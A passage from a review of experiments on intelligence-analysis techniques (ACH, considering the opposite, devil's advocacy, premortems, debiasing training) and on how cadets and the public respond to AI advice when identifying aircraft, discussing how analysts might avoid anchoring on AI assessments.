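The analysts' probabilities were also far too high in total. A man can belong to only one tribe, so the probabilities for the four tribes should sum to 1, but they summed to 1.77 in the ACH group and 1.54 in the control group, again without a significant difference. When the analysts judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the totals were close to 1, at 0.95 and 0.98. People tend to give a possibility more total probability when it is split into several parts, which psychologists call the unpacking effect.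 ACH encourages analysts to list more hypotheses but has no step for checking the total.

The technique's one clear success was in helping participants judge how useful the evidence was. The researchers asked them how useful each of the 12 facts was and compared the answers with how much each fact improved the chance of picking the right tribe. The correlation was 0.68 for the ACH group and only 0.17 for the control group. Heuer hoped that working across the rows would achieve this. But ACH users who judged usefulness well were hardly more accurate about the tribe than those who judged it badly, whereas in the control group better judges of usefulness were also more accurate. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the scoring step fails to use what analysts have learned from the rows. They had not predicted this result and want it replicated before anyone relies on it.

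The analysts' written working is consistent with this. In the ACH group, 23 of 25 analysts considered all 12 facts, compared with 17 of 25 in the control group, and 15 tested how much their conclusion depended on particular assumptions, compared with one control analyst. But most of the ACH group disregarded the method's scoring rule, only one used the rating scale consistently, and nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. All 16 control analysts whose working allowed the same check reached conclusions that matched their working.

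Sixteen analysts in the control group drew a matrix without being told to, so the trial compared ACH with the analysts' own ways of organising evidence, not with gut feeling. The choice of problem affected that comparison. An analyst could give a tribe one mark for each fact about the captive that holds for fewer than half its members. The table compares the result of this method with two calculations from the same figures.

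| Tribe | Share of population | Marks against | Probability, ignoring population shares | Probability by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 5 | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 5 | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 5 | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 7 | 15% | 31% |

Three tribes tie for first place, and the second most probable tribe comes last. In the experiment, 20 of the 25 ACH users gave at least two tribes the same rank, compared with 3 of 16 in the control group. Most of the ACH group also ignored the population shares, which would lead even an analyst who handled all 12 facts perfectly to pick the wrong tribe.

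Analysts often have to decide between a common explanation and a rare one, and they cannot choose their problems to suit the technique. The test is therefore relevant even if, as defenders of ACH could fairly object, the researchers chose a problem on which the method was bound to do badly. But a single problem cannot show how often ACH would do badly in practice.

The standard of accuracy is also open to question. The researchers applied Bayes' rule as if the 12 facts were independent within each tribe, but the facts include schooling, employment and social standing, which usually go together. An analyst who allowed for this would have given an answer further from the "correct" one. The researchers looked for signs of such reasoning in the written answers and found none, so the independence assumption probably did not affect the comparison much.

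The most common objection is that real intelligence work is messier than the trial's problem. Mandel and colleagues reply that if ACH does not help with a tidy problem, there is no compelling reason to expect it to help with a harder one. This reply is persuasive for the scoring rule but less so for the rest of ACH, which is partly meant to help analysts think of hypotheses they have missed and keep track of a large body of evidence. The trial supplied all four hypotheses and a single page of facts, so the analysts had little need for either kind of help.

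### Uncertain and overlapping evidence

Later experiments used evidence that more closely resembled real reports. Karvetski and Mandel asked 227 Canadian graduates to decide whether six graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. For each suspect, participants saw a police background check that described one answer as "likely" or "highly likely", along with claims from two informants. Each informant had a NATO reliability grade, from "completely reliable" to "reliability cannot be judged". Participants first gave the probability they attached to each phrase and grade, so the researchers could apply Bayes' rule to each person's own figures.

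The cases had no true answer, so the researchers could check only whether people's judgements were consistent with each other. ACH did not help on any measure. Its users followed Bayes' rule no more closely than the control group, their probabilities were no more likely to sum to 1, and their final choices matched their stated probabilities no more often. When two cases were identical except that the labels "gang member" and "street artist" were swapped, ACH users' answers differed by 0.22 on average and the control group's by 0.18. The gap between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance, but it goes against the belief that structure makes analysts more consistent.

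Both groups were too cautious. By their own figures, the evidence should have moved their estimates an average of 33 percentage points from an even chance, but it moved them only 13.

ACH users were also influenced by uninformative evidence. If a participant thinks an informant's claim is as likely to be false as true, it gives her no evidence about the suspect. Yet when such claims were in the matrix, they shifted judgments towards the hypothesis they supported, with almost a third of the effect of a completely trustworthy claim. An uninformative AI assessment might get undeserved weight in the same way because it has a row in the matrix, though nobody tested this.

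In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared ACH with a method based on the separate parts of Bayes' rule, using 147 participants according to the notes on Hypothesis. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people handle overlapping evidence, and ACH users' probabilities became less consistent with one another. In theory, Bayes' rule avoids ACH's counting errors, but this result suggests that replacing ACH with a Bayesian method would not by itself make analysts more accurate.

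In the same experiment, ACH users rated correlated items as if they were independent. Karvetski and Mandel add that this tendency grew stronger when the overlap was more obvious. A label such as "based on the same reports" may therefore not stop an analyst from counting an AI assessment twice. However, the participants were looking at numerical cues, and a plain warning about a machine's sources might work better.

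### Correcting and averaging the answers

The same researchers got more promising results by adjusting analysts' probabilities after the analysts had finished. In the British trial, Mandel and colleagues first made the smallest change that would bring each analyst's four probabilities to a total of 100%. If an analyst answered 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%, they took five points off each to get 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This reduced the average error of all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15. They then averaged the corrected answers across analysts, which reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below the original.

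The correction helped the ACH group more, because its totals were further above 1. Afterwards, the two groups' errors differed by only about 0.01. ACH's apparent disadvantage therefore came mostly from inflated totals, which an agency could correct with a spreadsheet.

The 61% figure is less impressive than it sounds. An analyst who ignored all 12 facts and wrote 25% for every tribe would have had an error of about 0.13. Copying out the tribes' population shares would have given about 0.10, almost as good as the corrected average of 50 analysts. The researchers found that averaging reduced the error of random numbers about as much as it reduced the analysts' error, because random answers average out at roughly 25% per tribe, which was not far from the truth in this case.

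The order of the tribes became more accurate as the researchers averaged the probabilities of more analysts. This did not happen with random numbers, so the analysts' probabilities contained some real knowledge. Most of the reduction in error came from averaging just two or three people. Giving more weight to analysts whose original probabilities were more consistent did not improve the results further.

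In the experiment by Karvetski and colleagues, too, correction and averaging greatly improved accuracy while ACH did not. Participants gave probabilities before and after using ACH. Karvetski and Mandel report that the averaged answers were more accurate before ACH than after it, and that the gap widened as more people's answers were averaged. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person but not errors that people share, so the widening gap suggests that ACH pushed people towards the same mistakes.

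An AI assessment could have a similar effect. Suppose three analysts work independently and each is typically wrong by 15 percentage points, in no particular direction. Their average will typically be wrong by about 15/√3, or 9 points. But if all three have read the same AI assessment and it has shifted each estimate 10 points in the wrong direction, averaging will not remove that error, however many analysts are added. An agency that wants the benefit of averaging would do better to collect analysts' estimates before they read the assessment.

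Correction and averaging require someone to collect probabilities. Mandel and colleagues point to a classified prediction market in which US analysts made forecasts and could see the combined estimate. Stastny and Lehner reported that its forecasts were substantially more accurate than those from conventional analysis on the same questions. Mandel (2019) advises some scepticism about this advantage and about whether combining many people's views explains it, though he had himself recommended that agencies look closely at such methods.

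Neither method shows an analyst why an AI assessment might be wrong. If the system missed a hypothesis or relied on a planted report, making its probabilities sum to 1 will not reveal the mistake. Correction and averaging could improve the estimate the analyst compares with the assessment, but she would still have to look for why the two differ.

### The evidence in favour of ACH

In 2000, Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, published an experiment that supporters of ACH still cite. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), Folker compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that ACH had a significant advantage. Cheikes and colleagues call the results mixed, because ACH helped analysts find the correct answer to only one of his two problems. Still, his participants were working analysts, and this is one of the few experiments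 in which ACH users did better at finding the right answer.

Stephen Coulthart gave ACH its most favourable verdict in a 2017 review, concluding that it was effective and that the evidence for it was highly credible. Mandel and colleagues reject this because the earlier experiments were small, some had no suitable control group, and almost none measured how accurate people's judgements were. They also point out that the MITRE experiment found no benefit for people with analytic experience. Coulthart wrote before the British trial and the two Canadian experiments, which have made his conclusion much harder to defend.

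ACH might work better in groups. Convertino and colleagues had nine groups of three students use a shared version of it. Dhami and colleagues recount that confirmation bias persisted in every group but was stronger when the members started with similar beliefs. All the groups used ACH, so the experiment cannot show whether the technique helped. It does suggest that differences of opinion reduce confirmation bias, and a team whose members have all read the same AI assessment might have fewer of them.

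A 2015 experiment by Murukannaiah and colleagues, with twenty students, tested an extended version of ACH in which users also set out their premises and answer critical questions about their argument. Those who used the extended version stated more of their assumptions and reasoned more repeatably than those who used ordinary ACH. This would help a reviewer see what an analyst had taken from an AI assessment. But Dhami and colleagues note that it is unclear how such additions would reduce bias or improve accuracy.

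Other studies have been less favorable to ACH. Kretz and colleagues found that 27 junior engineers did not consistently do better with ACH than with two other techniques, although neither was mainly designed for testing hypotheses. In an unreviewed study by Wheaton, people who did not use ACH were the most accurate, but Mandel and colleagues say the study gives too little information to interpret with confidence. Trent and colleagues trained army intelligence officers in ACH and repeatedly told them to use it, but the officers resisted.

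Mandel, one of ACH's leading critics, worked on three of the six experiments listed in the notes on Hypothesis. The other three, from MITRE, Whitesmith, and Maegherman and colleagues, do not show a general benefit either. In all six, most participants had little training or practice in ACH. Someone who has used the method for years might do better than an analyst who has just taken a half-day course, but an agency that teaches ACH in half a day should expect results more like those in the British trial.

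### Anchoring on somebody else's assessment

Of these experiments, only the MITRE one tested anchoring directly. Cheikes and colleagues arranged the evidence so that the first two batches favoured careless ramming and sabotage, while the later ones counted against both. By the researchers' ratings, friction was the best explanation by the end, but both groups gave the most points to careless ramming. The ACH group raised friction from 23 points to 32, while the other group lowered it from 30 to 29. This difference was not significant, and the researchers consider the experiment's evidence weak because participants did not always agree with them about how strong each item was.

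The anchor in that experiment was an impression participants had formed themselves, rather than a conclusion someone else had given them. Karvetski and Mandel's graffiti cases come closer to testing deference, because the background check gave participants the police's own judgement, for example that a suspect was "likely" a street artist. But every case included such a judgement, and the researchers never varied it while keeping the informants' claims the same. Their results therefore cannot show how much the police's judgement influenced participants, or whether ACH reduced that influence.

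Psychologists have studied a similar influence on expert witnesses, who may lean towards the side that hired them. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes experiments in which Sauerland and colleagues asked participants to play experts judging whether a witness statement was reliable. Each participant received a letter from the prosecution or the defence that stressed that side's position, and the letters could bias their judgements. Telling participants to consider information for and against the statement did not remove the effect, nor did giving them three alternative scenarios. Arbiyah and colleagues introduced an alternative before participants read the file, but this did not change their evaluations.

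Considering alternatives and looking at both sides are also parts of ACH, so these failures suggest that ACH could fail too. But the participants did not have to rate each item of evidence under each scenario, the step that worked best in the British trial. A letter from an employer may also create loyalty, which an AI assessment may not.

A direct test of whether ACH reduces anchoring on an AI assessment would give all the analysts the same reports but show some of them an assessment of 20% and others one of 70%. Half of each group would use ACH. If the analysts without ACH gave average estimates of 35% and 60%, the 50-point difference between the assessments would have produced a 25-point difference between their estimates. ACH would have reduced anchoring if the averages for its users differed by less than that. The researchers would also need to know how much weight the assessment deserved,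 to tell reduced anchoring from under-reliance. Some of the ACH users should rate the evidence before they see the assessment and others afterwards, to show whether the order matters.

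## Experiments on devil's advocacy, considering the opposite, premortems and training

In 2000, psychologists ran a similar test with car mechanics instead of analysts and a much simpler technique than ACH. Their experiment is part of a body of research, mostly from psychology and management studies, on other ways of challenging a judgement. None of these studies used AI, and their participants were mostly students, managers and members of the public rather than intelligence analysts.

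### Considering the opposite

Considering the opposite means asking why one's current answer might be wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, attribute several biases to people's failure to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested the remedy on confirmation bias in two experiments with 150 people. In one, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research for and against its power to deter murder. People in this position usually find more flaws in the study they dislike. Lord and colleagues told some participants to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side. This corrected the bias better than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

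Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) applied the same idea to anchoring in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 44 mechanics and 16 dealers, all with more than five years in the trade. He said his girlfriend had dented the car and he wanted to know whether it was still worth repairing. He told some of the experts that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks, and told the rest about 5,000. Each expert, with the car in front of him, said whether this price was too high or too low and then gave his own estimate.

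The experts who heard 5,000 marks valued the car at 3,563 on average, and those who heard 2,800 valued it at 2,520. The gap between these averages was 1,043 marks, nearly half the 2,200-mark gap between the suggestions, although the experts were experienced professionals and the number came from a customer who plainly knew less than they did.

The experimenter told the other half of the experts that a friend had called his figure too high (or too low), and asked them for arguments against the figure. Their average estimates were 3,130 and 2,783 marks. The gap between the averages fell by two-thirds, from 1,043 marks to 347.

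This experiment comes closest to testing whether people can resist a number that somebody else has supplied. The experts had their own evidence and knew how to use it, as a good analyst does. But the result is hard to interpret because the experts who listed arguments also heard a friend's opinion that contradicted the first, and this could have moved them even without the arguments. Mussweiler and colleagues point out that experts who found more arguments against the high figure gave lower estimates, but the correlation was weak, and they found no such link for the low figure.

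It is also uncertain whether the arguments made the experts more accurate. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Listing arguments brought both groups' average estimates closer to 3,300. But if the correct value was 4,500, the customer's figure of 5,000 was fairly good advice, and the experts who argued against it were 1,370 marks too low on average, compared with 937 for those who did not. An analyst who argues against a sound AI assessment could likewise become less accurate.

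In a second experiment, 31 students estimated how likely Chancellor Helmut Kohl was to win the next German election and how likely the opposition leader, Oskar Lafontaine, was to be nominated as a candidate. They first compared each probability with 20% or 80%, a figure the researchers said came from a device like a wheel of fortune. One group then listed three arguments for each outcome, another listed three against, and the rest listed none. Listing arguments for an outcome raised the estimates substantially and listing arguments against it lowered them substantially, but neither significantly reduced the gap between estimates made after seeing 80% and those made after seeing 20%.

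The anchor and the arguments seem to affect estimates separately. Students who saw 80% and argued against the outcome gave lower estimates than students who saw 20% and argued for it, so the arguments more than cancelled the anchor's effect. With about ten answers in each group, this reversal could easily be chance. But if the two effects are separate, considering the opposite leaves the anchor's effect in place and adds an opposing one, whose size depends on how persuasive a person's own arguments are rather than on how wrong the anchor was.

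A much larger experiment gives a better idea of how well a brief version of the technique works. *Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020) reports an online survey of 1,221 managers and employees in British public services. Participants set a deadline for answering citizens' emails and rated an employee's performance, each time after seeing either a low or a high figure. Before answering, half of them gave two reasons why the figure was too low or too high.

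| Judgement | Gap between high- and low-anchor groups, no reasons | Gap with reasons | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the car (Mussweiler and colleagues) | 1,043 marks | 347 marks | 67% |
| Email deadline (Nagtegaal and colleagues) | 20.0 days | 13.8 days | 31% |
| Performance rating out of 100 (Nagtegaal and colleagues) | 18.6 points | 9.8 points | 47% |

The researchers asked for only two reasons because longer lists can backfire. They cite an experiment on hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew the outcome all along, in which listing two reasons reduced the bias but listing ten did not. People who struggle to think of a tenth objection may conclude that the original answer was right. Requiring analysts to fill in a long form challenging every AI assessment could therefore strengthen their belief in the assessments.

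In both studies, the researchers told people which way the figure was wrong. Mussweiler and colleagues write that people who consider the opposite need not know the direction of the error, but in their own study the friend had told the experts the direction. An analyst who reads an AI assessment of 70% cannot tell whether the right answer is 50% or 90%. She could list reasons on both sides, but if each reason moves her estimate in the direction it supports, they would partly cancel out and leave her close to 70%.

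Two broader studies found evidence that debiasing reduces anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large average anchoring effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, and smaller effects where researchers had tried to debias people. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which varied the conditions experimentally with 1,968 participants, also found that anchors had less effect when they carried less information about the answer. An AI assessment is supposed to carry a lot of information, so it should influence an analyst more than a random number does, and some of that extra influence is justified.

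It is less clear why the technique works. According to Mussweiler and colleagues, someone who asks whether a German car costs 40,000 marks starts thinking of Mercedes and BMW, and these examples dominate the estimate. Counterarguments bring other examples to mind. But Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce an important finding behind this account, and the metastudy's results do not fit it well. An older explanation holds that people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no evidence of the one-directional adjustment from the anchor that this explanation requires. Without an agreed mechanism, it is hard to say whether the effect would hold for a fluent machine-written argument instead of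 a customer's guess.

Warning people about anchoring does not seem to reduce it. Mussweiler and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which participants were told that an anchor might distort their answers, and in which direction, but were influenced just as much. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) repeated three well-known anchoring experiments with 657 people in total and also found no benefit from forewarning. A label reminding analysts that an AI assessment may be wrong would probably do little to stop them anchoring on it.

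### Devil's advocacy

Devil's advocacy gives the job of considering the opposite to another person. Management researchers have compared it with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two plans based on opposing assumptions, and with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. In 1986, David Schweiger and two colleagues had groups of business students recommend what a company should do. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better recommendations than the consensus groups, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison over a longer period with middle managers who worked on strategic planning, and the groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry again made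 better decisions.

Part of the benefit may come from using what group members already know. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their members had produced alone, on average. This suggests that a devil's advocate is most useful when members have relevant knowledge they would otherwise keep to themselves. An advocate is less likely to help a team whose only knowledge of a subject comes from the AI assessment they are discussing.

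An analyst's situation with AI is closer to the expert-based approach, in which decision-makers receive a recommendation that nobody is assigned to attack. Valacich and Schwenk write in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* that past research found both conflict techniques better than the expert-based approach. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis had found clearer support for devil's advocacy than for dialectical inquiry. It seems reasonable to expect some benefit when the recommendation comes from a machine, but these experiments cannot show how much. Business cases also rarely have a correct answer, so researchers usually rely on raters to judge which recommendation is better. A report that discusses more objections can impress raters even if its conclusion is wrong.

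The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that an assigned advocate can replace somebody who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants considered how much compensation to award. Each participant learned that two other people also preferred a low amount. A third person, B, either agreed or argued for a high amount. When B argued for a high amount, some participants believed that B meant it, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The researchers wrote all the arguments in advance and gave B the same ones in both cases.

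When participants listed their thoughts about the case afterwards, those who had faced the devil's advocate mainly produced further support for the view they already held. In a follow-up experiment published in 2001, Nemeth and two colleagues varied what participants knew about the advocate's real opinion and looked at the solutions they proposed. Sincere dissent led to better solutions than every version of the role-play. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that someone who truly believes something else stimulates one's own thinking, but that one cannot really argue with a person who is pretending.

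Nemeth's results are compatible with Schweiger's, because a devil's advocate can be better than no dissent and still worse than a sincere dissenter. Her experiments also measured what people thought of and proposed, not whether their judgements were correct, so a sincere dissenter may make a group more inventive without making it more accurate.

If Nemeth is right, a manager who wants an AI assessment challenged should first look for an analyst who already disagrees with it. She is more likely to find one if some of the team worked on the question before reading the assessment. If everyone started from the AI's answer, she may have to appoint a devil's advocate, and the others may respond by thinking of more reasons why the AI is right. They may do this less than Nemeth's participants did, because they are defending the AI's conclusion rather than their own. An AI system told to argue the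 other side would also be playing a role, like an appointed advocate.

### Premortems

Supporters of the premortem often cite an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. They asked people to explain a future event either as something that might happen or as something that certainly had happened. Collins's *The premortem* reports that people who imagined the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the technique, later wrote that it increased the ability to "correctly identify reasons" by 30%, but the researchers had not assessed whether the reasons were any good. The error matters because an analyst can list 30% more ways for an AI assessment to fail without finding the one that applies.

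Collins also describes a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins in which 178 university students used one of five methods to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 influenza. Students who did a premortem, imagining that the plan had already failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or cons alone. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group.

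The experiment measured the students' opinion of the plan, not how well it would have worked, so their loss of confidence may or may not have been justified. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) has a similar problem. In its first experiment, 53 students evaluated a university's response to a computer security breach, and their confidence fell more after a premortem than after imagining success or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or in groups, and confidence did not differ significantly between the two conditions. An analyst working alone might therefore be able to use the technique, although a sample of 43 could easily be too small to detect a moderate advantage for groups.

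Lower confidence improves a judgement only if the original confidence was too high. Researchers often score probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. If an AI system gives its answers a probability of 90% and a premortem leads the analyst to write 75% instead, the average score improves only if fewer than 82.5% of the answers are correct.

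| How often the AI's answer is right | Average Brier score at 90% | Average Brier score at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The premortem helps with the overconfident system and does slight harm with the well-calibrated one. An analyst who does not know which system she has cannot tell from her loss of confidence whether the premortem helped.

The evidence that premortems can produce better reasons comes mainly from an experiment with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, which David Gallop and colleagues published in 2016. Collins recounts that teams of four to six people had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Some teams used a premortem and others used ordinary brainstorming. Senior academics, who did not know which method a team had used, scored each risk for creativity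 and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both. They also found more of the serious problems that the people running a real project of this kind had missed.

Comparing the teams' ideas with what really went wrong is a more convincing test than counting reasons or measuring changes in confidence, but the comparison used only one scenario, about an engineering plan. An analyst usually has to estimate what a foreign government will do, and she can find a plausible way to be wrong without knowing how probable it is.

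A shorter version of the premortem has also improved performance in a practical setting. In *Premortem light*, teams from an American officer-training programme worked through field challenges, using the technique for half and their usual planning method for the rest. With the premortem, they made better plans, made fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and the course took no longer overall. This is some evidence that a structured technique can do more than add work, at least when it is short. But the teams could see at once whether a plan was failing, while analysts may wait months to learn the outcome or never learn it.

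*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports the results least favourable to premortems. In three experiments and a pilot study, 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined doing badly became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined doing well. They also blamed their imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as luck and the weather. They were no more likely to try to improve their results, for example by researching the question or changing a prediction.

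An analyst might do the same with an AI assessment. She could explain its imagined failure by saying that the enemy leader changed his mind at the last moment, which is always possible and gives her nothing to check. But she has less pride to protect when the mistake would be the machine's, so she may find it easy to suppose that the system read a planted report or missed a hypothesis, and she can investigate both. A premortem limited to causes of this kind might be more useful than the standard version, but that would need its own experiment.

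### Training

Devil's advocacy and premortems have to be repeated for every judgement. Training would take less effort if its effect lasted and carried over to new problems. To test this, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded a set of computer games through its Sirius programme. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested two of them in *Debiasing Decisions*. In one, a detective story called *Missing: The Final Secret*, players made decisions that revealed their biases, and then received personal feedback and practice. Other participants watched a training video.

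*Debiasing Decisions* reports that the games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times. Bias also fell on types of problem that the training had not covered.

The second experiment covered anchoring, projection (assuming that other people think as you do) and representativeness (judging probability by resemblance). According to Cass Business School's *Video Games That Can Improve Your Decision Making in a Single Visit*, the game reduced these biases by 32% at first and 24% in the long run, compared with 25% and 19% for the video. The figures combine all three biases, so they do not show how much anchoring fell. The tests also used questions written to expose a bias soon after people had been taught what it was. A player might learn to recognise such questions without learning to notice an anchor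 in a long report.

Anne-Laure Sellier and two colleagues answered part of this objection by studying graduate students who had played a game designed to reduce confirmation bias. The students later solved a business case without knowing it was related to the training. In the case, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, students decide whether a racing team should enter its next race. The story and the prize money favour racing, but the data on past engine failures, read objectively, indicate that the engine will almost certainly fail.

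Trained students were more likely to withdraw the car, and untrained students wrote more arguments for racing. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* warns that this was a single field experiment. The case also has only one tempting answer, which is wrong, so training that made people hesitate over every attractive option would have produced the same result. A fair test of training for work with AI would also include tempting answers that are correct.

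Jennifer Stromer-Galley and colleagues asked whether a technique needs a fixed order of steps. People solved analytic problems in a web application unaided, with a conventional step-by-step technique, or with a set of tools they could use in any order. The flexible tools led to the best reasoning, which counts against the assumption that more structure is always better. The result suggests that an agency could offer analysts an assumptions check or a premortem as options instead of requiring a full sequence for each AI assessment. But raters judged the quality of the reasoning, which doesn't guarantee that the conclusions were correct.

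Researchers on the Good Judgment Project had a better measure, because they could compare forecasts with what happened. The project recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events in an IARPA-sponsored tournament. Some received less than an hour of training in probability, which taught them, among other things, to look for base rates and average several estimates. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's in each of four years.

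This gain in accuracy is modest, but it was on real political questions, and no experiment has shown such a gain as clearly for ACH. The volunteers were not professional analysts, and they had no AI assessment to consider. Training in base rates is probably the part most relevant to judging an AI assessment. An analyst who looks up how often similar military build-ups have ended in war has her own estimate before she reads the AI's, and she can use it to judge whether 70% is surprisingly high or low.

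## Experiments on how military and security personnel use AI advice

Techniques for challenging AI assessments are worth an analyst's time only if she would otherwise accept too many incorrect assessments. Researchers have studied how people respond to AI advice on military tasks, but mostly by testing officer cadets, soldiers and members of the public rather than intelligence analysts. Many of the tasks took only a few seconds.

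### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults to identify aircraft. They surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in 2022. Participants learned to tell their own side's planes from the enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five planes with feedback, then classified ten more with some features hidden and only 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

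After most answers, participants received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied the source of the advice and whether it was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. They showed no general preference for AI advice. They followed human advisers more often than AI when the advisers were well tested, but followed AI more often when the advisers were untested.

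How often people switched after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The predicted rate of switching was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% for people at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this view, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

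The switching rates alone cannot support this interpretation, because they include switches to both right and wrong advice. The share of switches to the AI's answer that corrected a mistake is a more useful measure. Among participants who had done badly during practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their knowledge of AI increased. Knowing more about AI may therefore help people tell good advice from bad, at least when they are unsure of themselves.

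Many participants also had good reason to take advice. Participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice planes correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser she has been told is well tested. Participants who got every practice plane wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one right. People also switched somewhat more often in the harder rounds. An analyst newly assigned to an unfamiliar country may likewise rely on an AI system more than a specialist would, and this may be reasonable.

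### West Point cadets compared with the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Their main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the plane's visible features.

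| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% understate over-reliance because they are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could be misled. The last row of the table covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. On this measure, cadets switched to the wrong answer about one time in twelve (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and members of the public nearly one time in five (15.0–21.3%). The intervals do not overlap.

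Kahn and colleagues call the 44–45% in the third row "algorithm aversion" and conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. The figure is probably much too high. They say they analyzed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of rounds is too large for that. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520. Because the AI was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of those rounds, or 260, but the analysis includes 516. The 1,592 rounds analyzed for the public also match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

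The estimates in the last row of the table support the same conclusion. If the AI was wrong in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, their 20 mistaken switches occurred in 7.8% of the 258 rounds with wrong advice. The same calculation gives 18.0% for the public. Both figures are close to the adjusted estimates of 8.3% and 18.2%.

This matters because Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to it. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy plane, learned that the AI agreed and kept her answer would count as having rejected right advice. This must have happened often, since the cadets had identified 77% of the practice planes correctly. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, they would already have agreed with the AI in 199 of the roughly 258 rounds with right advice, leaving 59 in which it could correct a mistake. They switched in about 29 of these, so they would have kept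 a wrong answer in about 30.

On these assumptions, cadets still rejected half of the AI's useful corrections, so they may well have under-relied on it. But they rejected useful corrections in about 30 of the 516 rounds, rather than 229. The assumptions are rough, because hidden features and a time limit made the planes harder than those in practice, and chance will have made the split between right and wrong advice slightly uneven. A count of the rounds in which participants actually disagreed with right advice would settle the question.

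By the same arithmetic, the cadets switched to a right answer about 29 times and to a wrong one about 20 times, which suggests that AI advice made little difference to their accuracy. Members of the public switched to a right answer about 78 times and to a wrong one about 143 times, so the advice probably made them less accurate.

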